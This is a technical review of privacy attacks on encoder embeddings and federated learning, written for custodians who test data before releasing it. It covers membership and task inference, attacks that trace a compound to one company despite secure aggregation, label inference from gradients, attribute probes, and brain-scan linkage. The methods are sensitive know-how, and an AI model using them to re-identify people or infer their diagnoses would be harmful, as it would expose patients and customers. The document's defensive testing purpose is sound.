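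Probes for sensitive diagnoses, trained on the model's embeddings, had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57. Many of the values are exactly 0.500, which is what a probe gives if it assigns everyone the same score. Given the first 50 codes of a record, the same model generated sequences that predicted substance abuse with an AUROC of 0.751. The information was evidently available to the model, so the low AUROCs may only mean that the probes failed to learn.

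Tonekaboni and colleagues checked two of their tests on a toy model with a planted rule that any sequence starting with 0 and 1 must produce a rare code. The rare code appeared in every sequence generated from that start and in about 2.5% of those generated after they changed the first digit, so the tests could detect memorisation when it was present. They did not run such a check on the membership attack. A custodian could do so by repeating a few volunteers' recordings many times during a trial training run. If the attack fails to identify even those volunteers, its failure to identify anyone else is weak evidence of safety.

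## Testing what partners learn from a jointly trained encoder

When several organisations train an encoder together, none of them knows every member of the training set, so none can run the membership tests alone. Each organisation is also a possible attacker, and what it can observe depends on how the data is divided among them.

### Two ways to train together

In horizontal federated learning, partners such as two hospitals with similar scanners hold the same kind of data about different people, and a server combines their updates to the shared weights. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026), whose contributors include staff of the Bank of New York and the Royal Bank of Canada, tests this arrangement for detecting payment fraud.

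In vertical federated learning, partners hold different data about the same people. Yu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning*, give the example of a bank that has people's transactions and an online shop that has their purchases. One partner, the label holder, also knows the outcome that the model should predict. The others are feature holders. Training goes as follows:

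1. The partners match their lists to find the people they have in common.
2. Each feature holder runs its data on a matched person through its own encoder and sends the embedding to the label holder.
3. The label holder combines the embeddings with any data of its own, predicts the outcome and measures the error.
4. The label holder returns a gradient for each embedding, which shows how the embedding should change to reduce the error, and everyone updates their part of the model.

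After training, a horizontal partner can use the encoder independently, but vertical partners have to keep exchanging embeddings for every new prediction. Yu and colleagues consider vertical training more exposed because each embedding and gradient belongs to one identifiable person, while a horizontal update averages over many records.

### What updates reveal

A horizontal partner can learn about the others' training data without seeing their individual updates. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018), the attacker saves each version of the shared model and subtracts the previous one. This gives the sum of all partners' updates, from which the attacker can remove its own. Against a gender classifier trained on people's location histories, the attacker could tell whether an exact history was in the training data with 99% precision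 and 100% recall. With photographs, it could tell whether a certain person appeared in a training batch with an AUROC of 0.9, even when half of the batch showed other people. The image attacks weakened with more than about a dozen partners, but many hospital projects have fewer.

Those models were classifiers. *Membership Information Leakage in Federated Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests attacks by one partner on jointly trained contrastive encoders. The simplest attack compares altered copies of an image, as EncoderMI does, and was 90.5% to 93.2% accurate on three collections of small photographs. Combining this similarity with the training loss and the encoder's most confident prediction raised the highest accuracy to 95.1%.

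In an active attack, the partner changes its copy of the weights to make the encoder worse on the target image, uploads them, and checks the next combined version. If another partner is training on that image, its updates should repair the damage quickly. In a simpler version, the attacker damages only a saved copy and measures how fast the loss rises, since it rises more slowly for members. This version was over 80% accurate with the best threshold.

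These accuracies are probably close to a worst case. Chen and colleagues trained the starting weights for 500 rounds to speed up overfitting, and after the first 100 rounds of joint training most of their attacks were only about 60% accurate. Sun and colleagues later found (2025) that raw embeddings could be enough for an attack, so a partner may not need the loss at all. *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the updates of all partners to infer whether a record belongs to one particular partner, while earlier attacks had mostly used the target's own updates.

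### Tracing a compound to one company

In MELLODDY, the joint project of ten drug companies, learning that a particular rival has tested a compound could disclose that rival's strategy, while learning only that someone has tested it is of limited use. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, explain that the companies trained a shared encoder, called the trunk, while each kept private the layers that predict its own laboratory results. They report an accuracy above 90% for membership inference on a single company's update.

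The companies therefore used secure aggregation, which lets a server add up updates without seeing any of them. Each pair of companies agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three companies' updates to one weight are 2, 5 and −1. The first and second share the secret 7, the first and third share 3, and the second and third share 4:

| Company | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
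|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +7, +3 | 12 |
| B | 5 | −7, +4 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −3, −4 | −8 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The server gets the correct total but cannot read any single update. MELLODDY added another mask, which all the companies knew but the server did not, so that the server could not read the total either. In Pejó, Remeli and Ács's *Privacy @ MELLODDY*, the project's privacy team says its main objective is to prevent attribution to one partner.

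The companies still see the total. *Collaborative Drug Discovery* (Pejo, Remeli and colleagues, 2022) tested what a curious company could learn from it, using public data split among ten simulated companies with between 256 and 68,359 compounds each. The model receives each compound as a fingerprint of 32,000 numbers, of which on average fewer than 70 are non-zero. A zero input produces a zero gradient for every weight attached to it. The attacker therefore flags a compound as part of the training data if, at every position where its fingerprint is non-zero, more than half of the weights have a non-zero gradient.

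This gradient attack needs no shadow model. In a test where half the batches contained the target compound, it was 82.4% accurate at telling which ones did. It flagged every batch that contained the compound, but also about 35% of those that did not, so its precision was 74%.

To identify the company, Pejo and colleagues compared successive versions of the model before and after a partner left. All ten companies trained for 30 epochs (passes over the data), then one left and the others continued for another 30. The attack flagged the target compound in 26 epochs before the departure and in none after it. If the 26 flags had been equally likely to fall in any of the 60 epochs, the chance of all of them falling in the first 30 would be

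$$\binom{30}{26}\Big/\binom{60}{26}\approx 3.9\times10^{-13}$$

They conclude that the departing company had the compound. Secure aggregation worked as intended throughout, and the attacker never saw an individual update.

The tiny probability shows that something changed when the company left, but it is weaker evidence that the company held the compound. With one company fewer, each combined batch contains fewer other compounds, so false alarms should become rarer for every target. An auditor should repeat the comparison with compounds the departing company never had. The attack also raised no false alarms in 30 epochs, which is surprising given its 35% false-alarm rate per batch, so this target may have been easier than most. If another company had also been training on the compound, the flags would have continued and the attacker would have learned little about the company that left.

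Still, the attack is plausible enough to plan for, and the same comparison works when a partner joins. Oldenhof and colleagues report that MELLODDY required every company to stay connected throughout training, and they suggest letting companies join or leave only in groups. If three leave together, the attacker can trace the compound to those three companies but not to a single one. A hospital consortium needs a similar rule, which should also cover a site that drops out because its server fails.

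Pejo and colleagues also tried setting small gradients to zero before sharing them. The gradient attack's accuracy fell to 50%, while the model's own accuracy rose from 70.8% to 73.4%. The attack works by looking for non-zero gradients, so zeroing most of them was bound to disable it, but an attacker who knew about the defence could look for a different pattern in those that remained.

### Why secure aggregation does not protect the finished encoder

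Secure aggregation produces the same total as ordinary addition, and therefore the same encoder. Anyone who receives that encoder can run membership tests on it as successfully as if the partners had exchanged their updates openly. Encryption has the same limit, because it hides a calculation only from people without the key, and the partners have to decrypt the result to use it. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, points out that partners who see neither raw data nor intermediate computations can still learn from how the shared weights change. Unlike organisation-level differential privacy, neither technique limits what the weights reveal.

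In the drug-discovery study, Pejo and colleagues also ran a second attack that used only the outputs of the trained trunk, which in their simulation were 40 numbers per compound. The attacker trained a shadow trunk, learned how its outputs differed between members and non-members, and used those differences to guess which compounds were in the real trunk's training data. The guesses were right 62% of the time. That is a modest result, and the attack can't identify which company had the compound. But it doesn't use model updates, so masking them doesn't prevent it. Later, *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy* (2025) found significant leakage from the predictions of published molecular models on every dataset it tested. Molecules from the rarer class, which are often the most valuable, were particularly exposed.

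Secure aggregation is still worth having. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) measured membership inference on patterns that several institutions had extracted jointly from immune cells. A coordinator who saw each site's result separately could infer membership with an AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.609 for one who saw only the merged result. Small sites benefited most, because the AUROC for separate results was 0.98 with 20 donors per site and 0.61 with 130.

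Researchers disagree about how well a sum hides one partner's contribution. *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* examines whether a server can tell which of two known updates a partner submitted in a single round. Other partners' updates act as noise, but they hide little when an update contains many numbers, because each number adds a little evidence. Assuming that the attacker knows both candidate updates exactly is a strong assumption, because this would require nearly all the data behind them. It is more plausible for a small site whose batch contains only a few patients.

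A consortium that uses secure aggregation should therefore run the same membership tests on the finished encoder as one that doesn't. It should also test the saved intermediate versions, which every partner has, and the differences between them.

### Task inference

A partner or an outside recipient may want to know whether a whole group's data was used in training. Abascal and colleagues (ICLR 2026) call this task inference. In their setting, many groups share one encoder, and each has its own small classifier on top. A "task" can be one person's photographs, a company's prediction problem or a topic. The attacker plays the coin-flip game described earlier, with tasks in place of people. The challenger trains the encoder $h$ on data from $T$ tasks, then gives the attacker only the embeddings of $k$ records $x_1,\dots,x_k$. The records come from one of those tasks if the coin lands heads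 and from a new task if it lands tails.

Abascal and colleagues expect an encoder to make records from the same task depend on one another more strongly if it has trained on that task. They measure this in two ways. With $e_i=h(x_i)$ and $d$ numbers per embedding,

$$V=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{c=1}^{d}\mathrm{Var}(e_{1c},\dots,e_{kc}),\qquad P=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}|e_i\cdot e_j|$$

$V$ measures how much the embeddings vary, averaged over their positions, and $P$ is the average size of the dot product between pairs of embeddings. Before computing $P$, the attacker can centre and rescale the embeddings so that no single direction dominates.

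For example, suppose three centred embeddings from one patient are (1.0, 0.2), (0.8, 0.4) and (0.9, −0.1). Their dot products are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.68, so $P$, the mean of their absolute values, is 0.81. For another patient with embeddings (1.0, 0.2), (−0.3, 0.9) and (0.1, −0.8), the absolute values are 0.12, 0.06 and 0.75, so $P$ is 0.31. The attacker would flag the first patient before the second. The attack takes about a tenth of a second.

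Ranking by the variance $V$ put members and non-members in opposite orders for the image encoders and the text encoder, so an attacker with no known members might flag non-members as members. The order for $P$ was the same in every experiment.

Abascal and colleagues tested their strong attacker, which had some of the task's training records, and their weak one, which had only fresh records. The table gives the dot-product attack's accuracy when it flags the highest-scoring half of the tasks. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Stack Overflow is a site where programmers post questions and answers.

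| Training data | Task | Strong attacker | Weak attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | One person | 80.0% | 52.4% |
| FEMNIST | One writer | 61.1% | 53.2% |
| Stack Overflow | One user | 98.7% | 58.2% |
| CelebA | One facial attribute | 68.9% | 52.5% |
| Stack Overflow | One topic | 87.0% | 85.9% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the strong attacker identified 61.2% of the people in CelebA and 98.5% of the Stack Overflow users. The weak attacker identified 2.9% and 8.2%. CelebA had 256 people outside the training set and Stack Overflow 128, so these false-positive rates depend on one to three people.

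The comparison is not quite fair to the weak attacker. In the tests on celebrities and on Stack Overflow users, the strong attacker had eight records, which make 28 pairs, while the weak attacker had four, which make six. Giving both the same number of records would show how much of the gap comes from the strong attacker having the actual training records.

### Why training records help

Abascal and colleagues explain the gap with a much simpler model, in which training means taking an average. Each task $i$ has its own centre $\mu_i$, drawn from a bell curve around a common centre $\bar\mu$ with variance $\bar\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The task contributes $N$ records scattered around $\mu_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The custodian releases $\hat\mu$, the average of all records from all $T$ tasks. The attacker averages the $k$ records it holds to get $\mu_B$, and computes

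$$z=(\hat\mu-\bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_B-\bar\mu)$$

If the task was not in training, the two factors are unrelated and $z$ averages zero. If it was, $z$ averages

$$\text{strong: }\frac{d}{T}\Big(\bar\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\Big),\qquad \text{weak: }\frac{d}{T}\,\bar\sigma^2$$

The first term comes from whatever distinguishes this task from others, such as a user's favourite subjects, and it helps both attackers. The second helps only the strong attacker, because the chance peculiarities of its records are also present in the released average. The task contributes $1/T$ of the release, and each dimension adds a little evidence, which gives the factor $d/T$.

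With $d=T=256$, $N=8$ and both variances equal to 1, the strong attacker's average is 1.125 and the weak attacker's is 1. At $k=4$, the standard deviation for tasks outside training is about 1.19, so neither attacker is reliable and the difference between them is small. The gap was far larger for the real encoders, as Abascal and colleagues acknowledge. A neural network can memorise individual records in a way that an average cannot, so the formula explains why a gap exists but not how large it is.

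The first term also suggests when fresh records should be enough. Stack Overflow users are distinctive (the median user posts on 31 of the 256 topics), and the weak attacker did better on them than on celebrities. For whole topics, fresh posts worked almost as well as training posts. The encoder had to learn each training topic to detect it, so what it learned carries over to posts outside the training set.

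The only hospital that treats a condition may resemble a topic more than a user, so an attacker with a few new scans from that hospital might be able to tell that it took part. This is an extrapolation, because Abascal and colleagues did not test organisations and trained their encoders with labels. Contrastively trained encoders may behave differently. A consortium of ten hospitals has too few members to estimate an AUROC, but it can retrain a smaller encoder ten times, leaving out a different hospital each time, and check whether that hospital's score changes more than it does between random seeds.

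### Matching customer lists

Vertical training can reveal membership before any model exists, because the partners first have to find the people they share, usually through private set intersection. *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) describes a version in which the partners compare hashes (scrambled codes computed from identifiers). Plain hashes of phone numbers are a poor choice because a partner can hash every possible number and look for matches.

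In a stronger version, each partner applies a secret key. One partner computes $H(x)^a$ modulo a large prime, where $H(x)$ is the hash of identifier $x$ and $a$ is its key, and sends the result to the other, which raises it to its own key $b$. They repeat this with the second partner's identifiers, starting with $b$. Because $H(x)^{ab}=H(x)^{ba}$, the codes masked with both keys match when the identifiers match, and neither partner can test guesses about the other's list without the other's help.

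This hides the people who are on only one list, but the partners still learn who is on both, because they need to know that in order to train. Suppose a bank with 100,000 customers and an addiction clinic with 2,000 patients find 500 people in common. The bank now knows the names of 500 customers who are patients of the clinic. It learns this directly from the protocol rather than by inference, so there is no false-positive rate to estimate.

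*Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training on everyone on either list. Each partner makes up features or labels for people it does not know, so that the other partner cannot tell which of its own people are shared. The model remained useful on two real datasets. In the example above, however, only 500 of the 101,500 people would have real data from both sides, so the method seems better suited to lists that largely overlap. A partner should also check whether a classifier can tell embeddings of made-up records from real ones, because the matching is no longer private if it can.

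### What vertical partners can infer about each person

The feature holder does not have the labels, but it may be able to read them from the gradients it receives. Suppose the label holder adds up the partners' outputs and converts the totals directly into probabilities. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each class is its predicted probability, with 1 subtracted if it is the true class. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the second is correct, the gradient is (0.2, −0.5, 0.3), and the only negative number is the one for the true class. *LEA* (2026) reports accuracy of up to 100% for this attack.

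If the label holder passes the embeddings through further trained layers, the signs no longer reveal the labels as directly. The feature holder can then attach a small classifier to its encoder and train it on a few known labels. According to *LADSG* (2025), earlier work assumed that the attacker knew 0.08% of the training labels, or 40 of 50,000. A dishonest feature holder can also enlarge its gradients during training so that the shared model relies more on its encoder. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) notes that many such attacks assume that a well-trained local encoder produces embeddings closely tied to the labels.

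Some of this success may be imputation. A bank with 40 known cases of default could predict other defaults from its own data without joint training. To measure what joint training adds, an auditor should train the same classifier on the bank's original data, with the same 40 labels, and compare its results with the attack's.

The label holder receives an embedding for each matched person, often with an identifier that it can connect to a name. It already knows that the person is on the partner's list, so it only has to infer the partner's data about them. It can train a probe to do this if it knows the relevant attribute for some of the people. Because the exchange continues after training, the same attack can also target people who become customers later.

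### A design for detecting bank fraud

*A Privacy-Preserving Hybrid Federated Learning Framework for Financial Crime Detection* (Zhang, Drew and colleagues, 2023) combines both kinds of training. A payment network holds transactions and knows which were fraudulent. Banks hold the status of the sending and receiving accounts, and a frozen account, for instance, can show that a payment is suspicious. Each bank trains a copy of an encoder to compress and reconstruct account data, and a server averages the copies. For each transaction, the banks send the embeddings of the two accounts to the network, which uses them to predict fraud.

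| Party | Already holds | Receives | Could try to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment network | Transactions and fraud labels | An embedding for each account | Account status |
| Bank | Its own customers' account data | Account numbers that the network asks about; the averaged encoder | Which accounts the network is checking; other banks' training data |
| Server | Nothing | Encrypted encoder weights | Little without the key |

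An advantage of this design over ordinary vertical training is that the banks cannot infer fraud labels from gradients, because their encoder trains without labels and the network sends no gradients back. The design also works well on synthetic data from the payment network SWIFT. The area under the precision–recall curve, a measure suited to rare events such as fraud, was 0.708 without added noise, compared with 0.704 when one party held all the data.

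Account data is much less protected than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They argue that the payment network cannot recover the data from embeddings because it does not have the encoder. But account status in their tests has only 12 possible values and every bank uses the same encoder, so there are at most 12 different embeddings. The network can group accounts with identical embeddings, and if it knows the status of one account in a group, it knows the status of them all.

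Encryption does not protect the embeddings from the network, which decrypts them to use them. The noise does not either, because the network adds it after seeing the clean embeddings and before training its fraud classifier. This noise may protect against someone who later attacks the classifier, though it lowers the precision–recall score to 0.684. To protect the embeddings from the network, the banks would have to add the noise before sending them. Even then, if they drew fresh noise for each request, the network could average 100 embeddings of the same account and reduce the noise to a tenth.

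The banks can test for this problem in minutes by listing every status next to its embedding and checking whether any two statuses share one. For richer account data, they need to run a proper attack. *HybridFL* (2026), a more recent design of the same kind, gives banks features that include the account holder's gender, country of residence and number of earlier suspicious-activity reports. The banks should train a probe for each of these features on embeddings from some customers and test it on embeddings from others. They should do this separately for fraudulent and legitimate transactions, since the network already knows which transactions are fraudulent.

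## Testing whether embeddings reveal personal attributes

The probe that banks should run on their account embeddings also works on many other kinds of data, because encoders tend to keep more information about a person than the task needs.

### Why encoders keep attributes nobody asked for

*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) introduced the term overlearning for when a model learns to recognise things its training task did not require. Song and Shmatikov trained models for simple tasks, took the embedding from the last layer before the prediction, and trained a small neural network to infer something else from it. In the table, the majority guess is the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer.

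| Data | Model's task | Withheld attribute | Majority guess | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | Whether a mortality index is above zero | Age, in nine bands | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Gender | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Faces (FaceScrub) | Gender | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Tweets | Author's age | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% |

Race and gender were almost unrelated in the UTKFace photographs (a correlation of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1), so knowing someone's gender would hardly help an attacker guess their race. The medical result is less surprising, because a doctor could guess a patient's age fairly well from the same record without any encoder.

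Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and then used them to embed faces of four races. Probes inferred race from these embeddings with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, almost as well as before. A custodian therefore can't rule out leakage of an attribute just because everyone in the training data had the same value for it.

They attribute this to the early layers of a network learning general features that are useful for many tasks. They found that the early layers of a gender classifier had learned very similar features to those of a model trained to recognise race or identity. They also conjecture that varied training data makes a model learn more general features. A gender classifier trained on photographs of 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of photographs of 50 people. This fits the conjecture but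 doesn't prove it, because the distance a model moves doesn't measure what it learned.

Those models learned from labels, but most of the sentence encoders that Song and Raghunathan tested a year later did not. They tried to use a sentence's embedding to infer who wrote it. The sentences came from books held out of training, by between 100 and 800 authors, and the attacker had 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author. An attack succeeded if the true author was among the attacker's five best guesses. Linear probes on contrastive encoders succeeded 1.5 to 3 times as often as probes on other kinds of encoder and earlier methods of identifying authors. The weakest attack used a network trained on the labelled sentences without embeddings.

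Contrastive training probably made authors easier to identify because the matching pairs were neighbouring sentences, which usually have the same author. If most of an author's sentences came from one book, the probe may have identified the author by recurring characters and subjects as well as by writing style.

The choice of pairs matters for medical encoders too. If developers treat two scans of the same patient as a matching pair, training rewards the encoder for keeping whatever stays constant about that patient. If they use two altered copies of one scan, training rewards it for keeping whatever survives the alteration, which can include a pacemaker because cropping or brightening an X-ray rarely removes one.

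### Running a probe

A custodian can test for attribute inference before releasing anything:

1. **Choose the attributes.** List the facts that the release is meant to withhold and that some recipient could know about some people.
2. **Collect auxiliary records.** Find records for which the attribute is known, and embed them with the same encoder and the same preprocessing as the release. (An attacker who cannot identify or run the encoder has to rely on labelled people within the file.)
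3. **Split the people.** Put each person, with all of their records, into one of three groups, for training, tuning and testing.
4. **Train two probes.** Start with a linear one, then try a nonlinear one such as a small neural network.
5. **Test on the held-out people.** Compare the result with the majority guess, and with imputation from the permitted task label.

A linear probe gives each position in the embedding a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

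$$\Pr(\text{attribute}\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}$$

Here $z$ is the embedding, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A linear probe cannot detect some patterns. Suppose people with the attribute have the embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and people without it have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No weighted sum separates the two groups, but the product of the two numbers does, since it is 1 for people with the attribute and −1 for people without it. A small neural network can learn a similar function. With few labels, the linear probe may still do better because it has fewer parameters to fit.

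An even simpler attack can miss the attribute. *VoxGuard* (2025) tested speech that software had altered to hide the speaker's identity. Attackers who compared embeddings by cosine similarity inferred attributes little better than chance, and often worse. Logistic regression, the linear probe described above, separated accents and genders almost perfectly in the looser of the study's two test settings. A custodian who tried only cosine similarity would have concluded that the altered speech was safe.

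Accuracy can mislead when an attribute is rare. In the Dunedin X-rays described earlier, 7.4% of images show a chest tube, so a probe that always predicts "no" is right 92.6% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging a probe's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. A probe that always predicts "no" gets 0% of positive cases and 100% of negative cases right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

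As in membership inference, an attacker can combine several records of one person. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) infers gender, age, accent and profession from each recording separately, then averages the probabilities across each speaker's recordings and picks the most likely answer. A custodian whose file contains several embeddings per patient should test both this attack and the single-record one.

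### Voices in sound recordings

Sound detection shows why the split has to be by person. Smart speakers and wearables may convert sound into embeddings and send them to a cloud service, which listens for alarms, breaking glass or coughing. The service has no need to know who is in the room. Chhaglani (2026), in *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, tested whether four widely used sound encoders reveal this anyway, using 100 two-second clips of speech from three men and two women. These are the balanced accuracies of linear probes:

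| Encoder | Which of five speakers | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 72% | 100% |
| PANNs | 52% | 83% |
| AST | 51% | 88% |
| YAMNet | 43% | 73% |
| Guessing | 20% | 50% |

The probe learned to identify speakers from a single two-second clip of each person, and it recognised them well above chance. For gender, Chhaglani randomly chose three-quarters of the clips for training, so the same speakers could appear in both training and testing. A probe that recognises the five voices could therefore predict gender by learning which three belong to men. Chhaglani acknowledges that the gender results apply to these speakers and not to new ones.

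A simple control is to test whether the probe can separate each possible pair of the five speakers from the other three. Only one of the ten pairs consists of the two women, so if the probe does just as well on the other nine, it has learned to recognise people rather than gender. For hospital data, the equivalent control is to give each patient a random made-up label and repeat the whole test. If no patient appears in both the training and test sets, the results for that label should be near chance.

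Chhaglani also measured leakage without training a probe for any attribute, by correlating each encoder's embeddings with those of an encoder built to recognise speakers. CLAP again had the highest correlation (0.73) and YAMNet the lowest (0.65), but the gaps between the other encoders were too small to rank them reliably. The method is useful to a custodian who has no attribute labels, but it shows only that the information in the two sets of embeddings is related.

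### How many labels an attacker needs

The number of labels available to the attacker varies widely between studies. Chhaglani's attacker had one clip per speaker, Song and Raghunathan's had at most 50 sentences per author, and Song and Shmatikov's had roughly 22,000 labelled patients for the medical records. An embedding helps an attacker most when labels are scarce, because the encoder has already learned which inputs are similar by training on a large amount of unlabelled data. With enough labelled records, an attacker could train a good model from scratch.

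A custodian should therefore repeat the test with, say, 10, 30, 100 and 300 labelled people, and compare these numbers with how many labels each kind of recipient could plausibly have. If the probe is still improving at 300, a recipient with more labels may do better than the test suggests. For a rare attribute, the main constraint is the number of positive cases. An attacker who needs 50 patients with a condition that affects 2% of people has to know the status of about 2,500 people.

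The people in the attacker's labelled data may also differ from the people in the file. In *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models* (2020), Pan, Zhang and colleagues embedded medical descriptions with Google's language model BERT and tried to infer whether each description mentioned any of ten body parts. An attacker with similar medical text was right 99.8% of the time. Without such text, accuracy fell to 74.8%, still far above the 50% expected from guessing if both answers are equally common. Body parts were an easy target because the text named them. With the same mismatch, an attack may fail to infer a diagnosis that a scan only hints at.

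A separate problem can arise when the attribute is more common in the attacker's data than in the file, or less common. If 30% of the attacker's own patients had a chest tube but only 3% of those in the file did, a probe will usually flag too many people. Its AUROC would hardly change if it still ranked people well, but most of those flagged could be false alarms. The custodian should report both the AUROC and the share of flagged people who are false alarms, and should test across hospitals as well as within one, as for the chest X-ray release.

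### Five encoders for brain scans

The 2026 study by Bajar and colleagues tests attribute inference and linkage on the same medical embeddings. The attacker has a file of embeddings, the public encoder that produced them and some other brain scans. None of the five encoders had been trained on either test dataset or trained to recognise people. Three were trained on brain MRI, DINO-ViT was trained on ordinary photographs, and SAM-Med3D was trained to outline organs in many kinds of medical scan.

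Both datasets include people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people. OASIS-2 covers 150 people with two to five visits each, at least a year apart. MIRIAD covers 69 people with up to nine visits, between two weeks and two years apart. MIRIAD originally had 708 scans, but Bajar and colleagues removed 185 that repeated another scan in the same session.

To infer sex, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and kept all of a person's scans on one side of the split. To link scans, they took each scan in turn as the released one and looked for the most similar embedding among all the other scans in the dataset. The similarity of two embeddings $z$ and $z'$ was

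$$s(z,z')=\frac{1}{1+\sum_k \frac{|z_k-z'_k|}{|z_k|+|z'_k|}}$$

Each difference counts relative to the size of the two numbers, so positions with small values matter as much as positions with large ones. The toy X-rays A and B from the start of the report have embeddings (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), which give a sum of 0.39 and a similarity of 0.72. X-ray C has the embedding (0.1, 0.9, 0.7), so the sum for A and C is 2.16 and their similarity is 0.32. The attack succeeds if the most similar scan belongs to the same person.

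| Embedding | Linkage, OASIS-2 | Linkage, MIRIAD | Sex, OASIS-2 | Sex, MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92.1% | 99.4% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| DINO-ViT | 82.4% | 97.5% | 78.9% | 87.2% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 66.5% | 97.1% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 57.6% | 97.3% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SAM-Med3D | 13.9% | 77.5% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| 15 anatomical measurements | 75.0% | 99.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
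| Guessing | 0.7% | 1.4% | 50% | 50% |

The sex columns show balanced accuracy. SAM-Med3D's linkage on MIRIAD is above 89% in the paper's text but 77.5% in its tables. The text's figures for some other encoders are also slightly higher than those in the tables, so the text may describe an earlier run that still included the repeated scans.

The encoders rank very differently on linkage risk and sex inference risk. AnatCL embeddings are the easiest to link on both datasets and reveal the least about sex. SAM-Med3D embeddings are the hardest to link but reveal the second most about sex, after Brain-MRI-SSL. A custodian who tested only linkage would choose SAM-Med3D and release embeddings from which sex can be predicted with 86% to 89% balanced accuracy. Five encoders are too few to show that reducing one risk generally increases the other.

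Preprocessing may explain part of the difference. AnatCL and 3D-Neuro-SimCLR, the two encoders that reveal least about sex, use brain scans that software has already aligned to a common template. This alignment can remove differences in head size, and men's heads are larger on average. SAM-Med3D uses no brain-specific preprocessing. Bajar and colleagues did not compare different preprocessing on the same encoder, which would be an easy way to check.

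Embeddings of eye photographs also identified people more reliably than they revealed personal attributes. In *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*, Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to recognise people by their retinas. It ranked the correct eye first in more than 97% of searches, but probes on its embeddings inferred sex with an AUROC of only 0.704 and smoking with 0.630. These AUROCs may be too high because the researchers split the data by eye, so one of a person's eyes could be in the probe's training data and the other in the test data.

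The 15 anatomical measurements come from FreeSurfer, a program that measures parts of the brain, and involve no learned embedding. They linked scans better than any encoder on MIRIAD, and better than three of the five encoders on OASIS-2. Anyone with a good set of brain measurements could therefore link many of these patients without an encoder. AnatCL's training used three kinds of anatomical description, and those descriptions alone linked scans almost as well as its full embeddings did. A file of AnatCL embeddings therefore needs at least as much protection as a table of detailed brain measurements with the names removed.

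MIRIAD has only 69 people, so a balanced accuracy of 95.5% in predicting sex means about three were misclassified, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 88% to 99%. Sex is one of the less sensitive attributes, and many releases include it openly. Bajar and colleagues did not test whether the embeddings reveal Alzheimer's disease, so a custodian who wants to withhold a diagnosis needs a separate test.

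Linkage rates depend on how many scans each person has and how many people the attacker has to search. When Bajar and colleagues cut MIRIAD to between two and five scans per person, to match OASIS-2, linkage fell only to 99.0% for AnatCL but to 59.1% for SAM-Med3D. If each stranger had a one in 1,000 chance of looking more similar than the true match, the attacker would succeed about 93% of the time among 69 people, but almost never among 10,000. In practice that chance varies from person to person, and someone with unusual anatomy might remain easy to find in a file of any size.

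### Do near-identical images explain linkage?

Researchers disagree about whether such results show that embeddings identify people or only that some images are nearly the same. The dispute began when Nebbia and colleagues (2025) reported in *npj Digital Medicine* that they could re-identify patients using features from foundation models, which are large encoders trained for many uses. They tested retinal photographs, cross-sectional scans of the retina and chest X-rays. Engelmann, Wagner and colleagues (2026) replied that near-identical images in the test data explained the result.

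According to Vargas Quiros and colleagues, Nebbia and colleagues matched 82.3% of retinal photographs to the right patient in a test group of about 180 patients. Patients across the whole dataset had an average of 21.7 photographs each, so some photographs were probably taken minutes apart. A match between two of these could depend on framing, lighting or a speck on the lens, none of which would help an attacker who has a photograph from another clinic.

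Nebbia and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Later accounts differ on what the team tested. Bajar and colleagues describe the encoders as frozen, while Vargas Quiros and colleagues describe a model fine-tuned to retrieve retinal photographs. The difference matters because fine-tuning for retrieval could teach a model to recognise patients, whereas a custodian normally releases embeddings from an encoder not trained for that purpose.

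The brain MRI study provides fairly good evidence that linkage doesn't depend on near-identical images. AnatCL linked 92.1% of scans in OASIS-2, where visits are at least a year apart. On MIRIAD, linkage stayed high for four encoders after same-session repeats were removed. If the paper's text describes an earlier run that included the repeats, removing them lowered linkage by about 12 percentage points for SAM-Med3D, the encoder that was worst at linking people, and had little effect on the others.

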